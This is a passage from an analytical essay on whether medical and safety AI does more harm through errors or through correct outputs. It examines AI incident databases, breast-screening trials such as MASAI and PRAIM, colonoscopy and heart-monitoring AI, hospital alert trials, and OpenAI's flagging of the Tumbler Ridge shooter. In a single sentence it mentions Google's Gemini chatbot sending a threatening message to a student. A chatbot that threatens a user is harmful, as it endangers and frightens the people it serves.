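In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 in which AI had contributed to harm. They took the incidents from three public databases that rely on media coverage and classified them using language models, with people checking samples. To find out whether companies had warned investors about the risks, they matched incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator.

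Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with filings from both before and after the harm. The researchers recorded where the harm first arose in each case. The table leaves out seven incidents in which companies had disclosed that type of risk before the harm but not after.

| Where the harm arose | Examples | Incidents | Share | Type of risk never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System capability | Errors, biased outputs, failures to perform | 1,107 | 58% | 44% |
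| Human interaction | Deception, over-reliance, exploitation by a user | 472 | 25% | 58% |
| Wider systems | Effects on jobs, markets, institutions or the environment | 315 | 17% | 60% |

The first row supports the sceptics' view, since more than half of the harm arose in the system's own outputs or behaviour. But the matched incidents are not typical of the full set. Deliberate misuse accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, while the category for AI safety, failures and limitations makes up 13% of the full set and 30% of the matched incidents. Some failures are counted in other categories, such as false information, so failures make up more than 13% of the full set. Still, these figures don't establish that most recorded harm comes from systems that fail.

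Companies' filings covered the types of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money, and that harms spread across society rarely do. Harms from correct outputs are not the same as social system harms, but a similar incentive may apply to both, because a patient who believes a company's software saved her life is unlikely to cost the company money.

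People who worry about correct outputs can also reply that incident databases are bound to miss harm from them. When a system malfunctions, someone can point to the mistake and a journalist can write about it, but often nobody knows there is anything to report when a correct output leads to harm. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies.

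South Korea's surge in thyroid cancer diagnoses shows how much a database of reported harms could miss. If AI had found those tumours, no patient could have known that her operation was unnecessary, so none could have reported it. Researchers recognised the problem only by comparing diagnoses with deaths across the country.

Even after that research came out, a database might have gained only one entry, because Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuing episode as a single incident. By that rule, thousands of needless operations would count the same as one threatening message that Google's Gemini chatbot sent to a student. MIDAS's 20,000 false accusations could also count as a single incident, so the rule hides the scale of failures as well.

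The classification makes harm from correct outputs harder to find even when someone reports it. It has categories for system failure, misuse and over-reliance, but no general category for correct findings that people handled badly. The closest is a privacy category that includes correctly inferring sensitive information about someone. A needless thyroid operation would have to go under another category, perhaps over-reliance.

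These gaps don't show that correct outputs do a lot of harm, because reports would also be scarce if the harm were rare. Most of the omissions that Wu and colleagues worry about would never reach a database either, because a patient who never hears about a treatment wouldn't know to complain. Better reporting could therefore strengthen either side's case.

None of these sources measures both kinds of harm in the same group of people. That would require audits that follow patients from the AI's output to the final outcome. The sources do show that failures and omissions are serious enough to deserve attention, whichever kind of harm turns out to be greater.

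The answer may also change as systems improve, since fixing a detector's errors doesn't prevent overdiagnosis. Even if the sceptics are right about the products that Raji and colleagues studied, they could be wrong about more accurate ones.

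## Does AI screening find more disease worth finding?

Breast screening is the best place to test whether the case for restraint applies to AI, because Swedish researchers have run a large randomized trial of AI in a national programme. If most of the extra cancers that AI finds would never have caused harm, women will get more diagnoses with little benefit. If most are dangerous cancers caught early, fewer women should later be diagnosed with advanced disease.

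### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The women were aged 40 to 80, and most had a mammogram every 18 months to two years.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study in which a commercial AI program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or less, and two read each scan that scored 10, a group that made up about 7% of the total. The program also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the scan before turning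 on the marks.

The radiologists, not the software, decided which women to recall for more tests. They were supposed to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The results therefore describe radiologists and software working together.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
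| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| – invasive | 270 | 217 |
| – in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers over two years | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) with 44% fewer readings. This is a clear success when judged by errors, because radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives.

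The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*).

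This is a fall of 12%, but it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The trial's formal aim was only to show that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded.

The ecancer press summary *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI reduced breast cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. That is true only of interval cancers. Total diagnoses, including cancers found at screening, rose from 355 to 420.

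### The 65 extra cancers

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but interval cancers fell by only 11. That leaves 65 extra diagnoses, or about 1.2 for every 1,000 women, with a rough 95% range of 10 to 120 extra diagnoses. If AI had only brought forward diagnoses that would have happened within two years anyway, the rise at screening would have matched the fall in interval cancers.

Some of these 65 women had a cancer that would otherwise have been found more than two years later, perhaps at their next mammogram. The others were overdiagnosed. Two years of follow-up can't show how many women were in each group, but the types of cancer give some indication. The table below combines figures from the two papers. "Aggressive" means every invasive subtype except luminal A, which usually has the best prognosis.

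| Type of cancer | Change at screening | Change in interval cancers | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive invasive | +21 | −16 | +5 |
| Other invasive, mostly luminal A | +32 | +2 | +34 |
| In situ | +23 | +3 | +26 |
| All | +76 | −11 | +65 |

For aggressive cancers, the number of extra detections almost equals the fall in interval cancers, as expected from successful early detection. Nearly all the extra detections without a matching fall in interval cancers are in the other two rows, where overdiagnosis is most likely. However, a slow-growing cancer that will eventually be dangerous may also take more than two years to cause symptoms, so early diagnosis could produce the same pattern. The numbers in each row are also small enough for chance to have had a large effect.

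The investigators think AI is mainly finding cancers that matter. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in ecancer's summary that better early detection "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers" between screenings. The AI group had 43 aggressive interval cancers, compared with 59 in the other group, and 38 interval cancers larger than 2 cm, compared with 48. Including those found at screening, the AI group had 82 cancers larger than 2 cm and the other group had 96. Overdiagnosis can't explain why the AI group had fewer large cancers, but chance could.

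The cancers found at screening also support the investigators. AI-supported screening found 16 triple-negative cancers, an especially aggressive type, compared with six under the usual arrangement. Of the 58 extra invasive cancers no larger than 2 cm, 45 were larger than 1 cm. Of the 21 extra ductal carcinomas in situ, 12 were high-grade, meaning the cells looked very abnormal and were likely to become invasive, and none were low-grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by European experts, concludes that the results suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

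The same papers also support a less favourable reading. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that the other nine extra ductal carcinomas in situ, all intermediate-grade, could add to overdiagnosis. The number of in situ cancers found at screening rose by half, but the number found between screenings did not fall.

The trial's improvement in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, doesn't show whether the extra cancers were worth finding. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, so each overdiagnosed cancer raises it. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the AI group's sensitivity to 273 out of 355, or 76.9%.

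In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Lång says the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". Even if she is right, the fall in that rate may be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that AI saves lives. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that none of the trial's three analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis as an outcome.

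Neither extreme seems likely. If the fall in interval cancers is real, about 11 of the 76 extra cancers would have caused trouble within two years, so *q* for these marginal findings is at least one in seven. That is far higher than for small thyroid cancers, and above the threshold of 0.1 in the earlier made-up example. But the large rise in grade I and in situ cancers very likely includes some overdiagnosis.

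Later screening rounds could narrow the range by showing how far the control group catches up, as in the Malmö trial. Lång says in ecancer's summary that studies of future rounds will help show the long-term benefits and risks.

There may not be much time for a fair comparison. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using AI. If women in the control group have AI-supported screening at their next visit, the software will find their harmless tumours too. The two groups' totals would then converge even if all 65 extra cancers had been overdiagnosed, and researchers could wrongly conclude that AI had only found those cancers earlier.

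### More in situ cancers in Germany

Other programmes have also found more cancers with AI. Wang and colleagues report that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens while false positives fell. A British trial found that AI could increase detection by 10.4% (Pickover, 2026, *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload*). The rise in detection is therefore probably real, but the mix of extra cancers varies.

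The largest study is PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read every scan, and each chose whether to use the AI. The software labelled more than half of the scans "normal". If a radiologist passed a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

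| Cancers found per 1,000 women, after adjustment | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 |

About 60% of the extra cancers were in situ, compared with 30% in MASAI, and the rise in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, detection rose by 30% for the least aggressive grade and fell by 29% for the most aggressive. This looks more like overdiagnosis than the MASAI results do. Eisemann and colleagues raise this concern, but add that some of the in situ cancers might have become invasive and appeared later. They say it will take two to three years of follow-up to find out.

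The safety net shows more directly what AI adds. In the AI group, its alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses in women whose scans a radiologist had first read as normal. Most of these cancers were invasive (142, compared with 61 in situ). The second radiologist might have caught some of them without the alerts.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because women were not randomly assigned to its two groups. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for scans labelled "normal" and switched to their old software for harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but may have missed some differences between the groups. Some of these researchers also work for Vara, which makes the AI viewer.

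### Using AI to choose who gets an MRI

AI can also help doctors decide whom to test. MRI finds more breast cancers than mammography, but it costs too much to offer to everyone. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, software scored the normal mammograms of 59,810 women for signs of a missed cancer. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the software rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high-risk. Researchers then randomly assigned 1,315 of these women to be offered an MRI or to receive ordinary screening alone.

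*The Lancet* published the results on 30 November 2026. The main outcome was "early detection failure", which meant an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that over 27 months this happened to 26.1 per 1,000 women who were not offered MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 who were. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly 17 women compared with three.

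These are small numbers, but the difference is much larger than in MASAI. Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with very dense breasts. Among the women the AI rated low-risk, who were not part of the randomized comparison, just under three per 1,000 had an early detection failure. The software therefore seems good at picking out women whose mammograms have missed something.

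The outcome measure can't reveal overdiagnosis, though. If MRI finds a harmless 5-mm tumour and a surgeon removes it, the woman's result counts as a good one. Calculating a remainder like MASAI's would require the total number of cancers in each group. Gudmundsson adds that the effect on deaths is unknown and that regulators haven't approved the software for use in clinics.

AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not lower the rate of advanced cancer. Thyroid screening in Korea followed a similar pattern.

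ScreenTrustMRI still shows a way for the two sides to agree, because the software may help doctors focus on the women most likely to have a dangerous cancer. More than 90% of the women with normal mammograms would not need an extra scan.

### Selling risk scores to women

Some companies already sell AI risk scores directly to women. Clairity Breast, which American regulators authorised in June 2025, uses a mammogram to estimate a woman's five-year risk of developing breast cancer. It rates a risk below 1.7% as average and above 3% as high. Schwitzer (2026), in *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, quotes the family doctor Kenny Lin, who says the health company Everlywell charges $249 for the test and doesn't require a doctor's order.

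Lin objects that nobody knows whether more accurate scores improve women's health, though he doesn't claim that the scores are wrong. A woman with a high score might have more scans or take a preventive drug such as tamoxifen. In trials that selected women by older risk assessments, these drugs reduced breast cancer diagnoses but not deaths. Lin also says it's unclear whether a high score would persuade women to exercise more or drink less.

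Welch, whom Schwitzer quotes from *The New York Times*, worries about the extra scans and biopsies. "People can get hurt in that process," he says. He would prefer a test that predicted who was likely to die of breast cancer, because doctors could help those women most.

His distinction matters because the company trained its model on mammograms matched with what happened over the next five years, so a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer would count as a case the model should have predicted. Selling the scores could also make them self-fulfilling, since women with high scores will have more scans, which will find some cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

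Low scores could do harm too. Debra Monticciolo, a radiologist whom Schwitzer also quotes, fears that women with low scores will think they don't need to worry and will skip screening. If a woman skipped screening for this reason and a treatable cancer went undetected, she would suffer an omission harm, even if the score was well calibrated.

Selling these scores to anyone who wants one seems premature until a trial shows which response to them helps. The best argument for selling them is that a trial like ScreenTrustMRI shows AI can identify women who benefit from more screening. But that trial tested different software, which looked for cancers that mammography had missed, and offered the high-risk women a specific next step. Everlywell tells customers to take the report to their doctor, who may have no good evidence about what to do with it.

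### Small polyps in the bowel

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, and AI can highlight them on the screen. The main targets are adenomas, benign growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Most small ones never do, so the bowel, like the breast and thyroid, can hold a reservoir of growths that would never cause harm.

Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in small adenomas. The share of patients with a detected adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. A second trial of 1,058 patients had a similar result. Neither trial measured whether fewer people got bowel cancer or died of it.

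Acting on one of these findings is usually less of a burden on the patient than acting on a breast cancer, because the doctor can remove the polyp during the same examination. The larger burden comes later, since guidelines recommend an earlier repeat colonoscopy for patients with several adenomas. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Colonoscopy Surveillance After Polyp Removal* (Mori et al., 2023) pooled nine trials and found that the share of patients who needed intensive follow-up under American guidelines rose from 8.4% to 11.3% with AI.

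In 2025 two guideline panels weighed this burden against the chance of preventing cancer. A panel working with *The BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use of AI detection, while the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way. Both accepted that AI finds more adenomas but were unsure how many cancers this would prevent. Patients also differ in how many extra colonoscopies they would accept for a small reduction in cancer risk.

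### Continuous heart monitoring

The Danish LOOP trial tested whether automated detection of atrial fibrillation prevents strokes. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, and blood thinners reduce the risk. The condition often comes and goes without symptoms, so a device that monitors the heart constantly should find people who need treatment.

In *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, Svendsen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,004 people to usual care or a small monitor under the skin. Participants were aged 70 to 90 and had at least one other risk factor for stroke. The monitor detected irregular rhythms automatically. Doctors checked the recordings and recommended a blood thinner if an episode lasted at least six minutes.

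| Over about five years | Monitor | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started a blood thinner | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Had a stroke or a clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Had major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |

For every 1,000 people with a monitor, 196 more had a diagnosis and 166 more started a blood thinner. There were 11 fewer strokes or clots and 8 more cases of major bleeding, but both differences could be due to chance. The results are compatible with either a useful reduction in strokes or no reduction.

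Blood thinners do prevent strokes when doctors find atrial fibrillation in the usual way. The likely explanation is that many of the episodes the monitor found were short and carried less risk, so *q* was lower for these findings. Svendsen and colleagues suggest that some atrial fibrillation may not be worth screening for, and that some cases found by screening may not need a blood thinner.

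## Do correct alerts improve patient care?

The LOOP monitors changed both what doctors found and what they did about it, so the trial can't separate their effects. Some trials of hospital alerts can, because a computer checks every patient's records in the same way but shows its alerts to staff for only half of the patients. The computer's findings are equally accurate in both groups, so any difference in patients' outcomes must come from chance or from what staff do after seeing an alert.

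### Kidney injury alerts

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert this way on 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms, and doctors fail to record it in more than half of cases. Patients who have it are nearly ten times as likely to die in hospital.

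The alert was a simple rule based on the standard definition of the condition, not a learned model. The definition depends on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A patient qualified if their creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past week. The alert was therefore correct almost by definition. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients did not have the condition, because of laboratory errors.

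The alert appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It linked to a list of tests but did not recommend a treatment, since no treatment is proven to work for the condition as a whole.

Staff responded slightly to the alerts. They ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, and they recorded the kidney injury more often. But patients were no better off. Within 14 days, 21.3% of those with alerts had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without.

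The average hides a large difference between hospitals.

| Deaths within 14 days | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

If patients with alerts had died at the same rate as those without, the non-teaching hospitals would have had about 27 fewer deaths and the teaching hospitals about 27 more. The apparent benefit at the teaching hospitals could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18), but the apparent harm at the non-teaching hospitals is harder to attribute to chance (*p* = 0.003).

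### Possible explanations for the extra deaths

Chance is still a serious possibility. The two non-teaching hospitals had only 765 patients. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Some grouping of six hospitals will probably make an alert look dangerous by chance, so the *p*-value overstates the evidence.

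The death rate among patients without alerts was 8.6%, which was not unusually low, since it matched the rate at the same two hospitals two years earlier. Differences between the groups at the start explain only part of the gap. After the researchers adjusted for age, illness and other factors, the increase in the risk of death with alerts fell from 82% to 58% (95% confidence interval 8% to 131%).

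Wilson and colleagues first suspected the extra fluids, which can overload the heart and lungs. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found no sign that fluids were responsible. They also could not trace the deaths to drugs, visits from kidney specialists, the type of staff who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts on the system. However, they could have missed a real cause because they had only 92 deaths to analyse.

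They also suggest some plausible causes, but they couldn't test them, and none has direct evidence. The alerts may have distracted staff from more important problems. Large teaching hospitals may have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch mistakes made in responding to an alert. Doctors may also have felt they had to act, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit, as they do in cascades after incidental findings.

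The trial is strong evidence that this alert doesn't help the average patient, but much weaker evidence that the alert caused deaths. It also can't show that teaching status was what mattered.

### Alerts that name a medicine

A doctor who reads that a patient's kidneys are failing may not know what to do next. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a more specific alert. The alert listed any drugs the patient was taking from three groups that can affect the kidneys, with a prompt to consider whether the patient needed them and a link to the screen for cancelling them. The trial included 5,060 patients at four teaching hospitals.

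| Type of drug | Advice in international guidelines | Stopped within 24 hours, with alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen | Stop | 82% | 79% |
| Certain blood pressure drugs | Consider stopping | 71% | 62% |
| Acid suppressants (proton pump inhibitors) | None | 22% | 17% |

Doctors stopped more drugs with alerts, but the effect on patients was unclear. Among patients with alerts, 23.1% died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 25.3% of those without. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

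Doctors were already stopping most of the painkillers, the drugs for which the medical advice was clearest, so the alert had the least room to help there. Stopping more blood pressure drugs made no difference to patients. Only patients on acid suppressants seemed to benefit. Among them, 27% of those with alerts had bad outcomes, compared with 31% of those without. Stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of this estimated benefit. The alerts may have led doctors to look after these patients better in other ways, or the result may be due to chance.

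Comparing the two trials provides little evidence that naming an action makes an alert work. At the same four hospitals, the estimated change in the risk of a bad outcome was −3% (95% confidence interval −13% to +7%) with the general alert and −8% (−17% to +1%) with the specific one. These ranges overlap heavily. The second trial also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and included only patients on the listed drugs.

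Wilson and colleagues also wanted to include the two non-teaching hospitals, with a separate safety check. An ethics board refused, even though an early analysis had found no harm at the teaching hospitals. The refusal may have protected patients, but it also kept the trial from showing whether the earlier deaths were a coincidence.

### Warnings from heart traces

The best evidence that AI alerts can save lives comes from Taiwan. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a machine-learning model that uses an ECG to estimate a hospital patient's risk of death. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients, treated by 39 doctors, to have the model's alerts switched on or off.

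The software sent a warning when a patient scored higher than 95% of the general population, as about 10% of hospital patients did. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is about one fewer death per 140 patients, though the confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death runs from 1% to 30%.

The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, as would be expected if the alerts caused it. Among these patients, those in the alert group had a 31% lower risk of death and received more intensive care. Their rate of death from heart disease was 0.2%, compared with 2.4% without alerts, but that probably means about two deaths compared with 20, so the true effect could be much smaller.

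Lin and colleagues don't know exactly how the warnings saved lives, and 13 of them could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. If the warnings did prevent deaths among high-risk patients, they also made the model look less accurate, as preventive treatment does in van Amsterdam and colleagues' analysis.

Other trials suggest that the response to an alert matters more than the technology. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial of 43,234 patients in which software looked for a type of heart attack caused by a blocked artery. Doctors know to treat this by opening the artery with a balloon as fast as possible. Among emergency patients, the alerts cut the median time from arrival to treatment from 96 minutes to 82.

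By contrast, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software that looks for weak pumping of the heart. The natural next step is an ultrasound scan of the heart, but 17.1% of patients had one with the software, compared with 17.3% without it. The death rate, unsurprisingly, didn't change either, since doctors hadn't changed what they did.

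### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need antibiotics quickly. Many hospitals use alerts for it, but evidence that they work is mixed. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomized trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to an 18% increase. In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients received them only about five minutes sooner with alerts.

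SCREEN, a much larger trial, covered 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals. Its alert also used a simple rule: a patient had to have at least two of three warning signs, which were fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Each ward started with silent alerts and switched to visible ones at a randomly chosen time.

According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients with visible sepsis alerts died in hospital, compared with 3.1% of those without, but after adjustment the alerts appeared to reduce the risk of death by 15%. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that a benefit this small shouldn't change what hospitals do, and that patients suffered from overtreatment. Those with visible alerts had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes illness after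 antibiotic use.

Some adjustment was clearly necessary because most patients with visible alerts came later in the trial, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. They were also more likely to have weak immune systems. If a sicker group died at the same rate, the alerts may well have helped. But sicker patients would also have had more dialysis and infections anyway, so the evidence for harm needs the same adjustment, and anyone who distrusts the adjusted fall in deaths should be equally cautious about the harms.

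Even if the harms are real, correct alerts may not have caused them. Many patients with two of the warning signs don't have sepsis. When a doctor gives these patients antibiotics because of an alert, the alert is accurate about their breathing and blood pressure but is a false alarm for sepsis.

British evidence is also mixed. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, studied four groups of hospitals before and after they introduced digital screening. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four groups, but when the researchers adjusted for existing trends and the mix of patients, only one group had a significant fall linked to the alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients, found a significant fall in deaths in two of the three groups that introduced screening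 tools, one of which used paper.

### General warnings of deterioration

Some systems warn that a patient is getting worse without naming a disease. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of one such system, a machine-learning model that analyses nurses' records in real time, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units randomly assigned to use the model, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, a difference of one death per 250 patients.

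*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) also found no benefit to patients from screens that showed how each patient's risk was changing, even though staff had been trained to use them. The researchers had to exclude the 11% of patients whom staff moved into or out of beds with screens. Staff tended to move sicker patients to those beds, which suggests that they found the screens useful but makes the comparison less reliable.

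RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, used a model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When a patient reached the highest category, the system alerted a rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The teams saw 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise.

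Three of the 11 hospitals were non-teaching, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that alerts are dangerous in such hospitals, although the overall figure doesn't show how each hospital did. The study was also a before-and-after comparison, and the hospitals trained their staff at the same time. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

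Whether alerts seem to succeed can depend on what researchers count. The New Jersey alerts were supposed to work by prompting more calls to the rapid response team. But *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study of 9,938 patients at one hospital, counted such calls as a bad outcome, along with transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. It reported that the combined rate of these outcomes fell by 10.4 percentage points. Deaths are a better measure, because more treatment can mean either a timely rescue or a cascade of unnecessary care.

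### Alert fatigue

Staff who see too many alerts start to ignore even the important ones, a problem called alert fatigue. Karin Molander, an emergency doctor who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that false alarms from some sepsis systems are so common that staff turn off the alert "without even acknowledging it".

Correct alerts can also cause fatigue. The first kidney trial at the six hospitals generated 226,316 alerts, including silent ones, or about 38 per patient. Nearly all were true, but most repeated something the system had already flagged. Even a detector with no false positives could take up a lot of staff time, and if that made staff miss something else, it would harm a patient who had no alert.

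Many alerts don't get a response. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of flagged patients within a day. Those patients had about half as many cardiac arrests on the ward as the other flagged patients, but this doesn't show that responding helped, because staff chose whom to respond to and may have left out patients they thought were beyond help.

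### What makes an alert useful

Alerts seem to help only when staff can respond with an effective treatment. The contrast between the kidney and heart attack alerts is consistent with this, although the heart attack result concerns speed rather than survival. An alert also can't help if doctors would have given the right care anyway. In the kidney drug trial, an alert about painkillers could help only the roughly one patient in five whose doctor would otherwise have continued them.

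There is less evidence that alerts work better when they name a specific action. The two kidney trials don't show a clear difference, and general warnings of risk reduced deaths both in Taiwan and in the trial that used nurses' records. Specific instructions can also change what doctors do without a visible benefit to patients. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial in which AI feedback raised compliance with a standard set of sepsis treatments from 70.1% to 82.9% but had no significant effect on deaths. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could easily have missed an effect on deaths.

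Staff interviewed by Honeyford and colleagues said alerts worked better when they weren't part of several competing systems. That is believable, but the evidence for it is mostly staff opinion. When the kidney researchers accounted for other alerts, the link between kidney alerts and deaths at the non-teaching hospitals didn't change.

To improve care, an alert probably needs people ready to respond more than anything except an effective treatment. The British staff also credited emergency teams available day and night. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the New Jersey hospitals deliberately sent alerts to the rapid response team rather than to the patient's main doctor or nurse. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which a sepsis alert also went to a pharmacist. Patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead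 of 3.0, and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

But these studies tested an alert and a response team together. None gave every ward the same alert and only some wards a team, so the importance of the team is still a conjecture. The extra staff might even have helped as much without the alert.

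## Do police, schools and welfare agencies respond in proportion?

People whom software flags to the police, a school or a child-protection agency often can't refuse what follows, whereas a hospital patient can usually refuse the treatment that follows an alert, as Mr. Baker refused surgery. They may also bear the risk of a response that benefits somebody else. When police visit a man who has written about killing people, he bears the risk of the visit and his possible victims benefit, while a cancer patient risks an operation in the hope of living longer.

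These are reasons to demand better evidence before acting on a flag. However, a missed case can do far more harm here than in medicine, because one person can kill many others.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. The flag was correct, since the staff who reviewed the account agreed that it broke the company's rules. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, about a dozen employees looked at the posts. The company debated whether to tell the police, then banned the account without telling anyone.

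On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims were children, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

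OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the account (O'Leary, 2026). They may have been right, because the attack was still eight months away. A rule that requires danger to be imminent will miss people who take months to prepare, even if staff apply it carefully.

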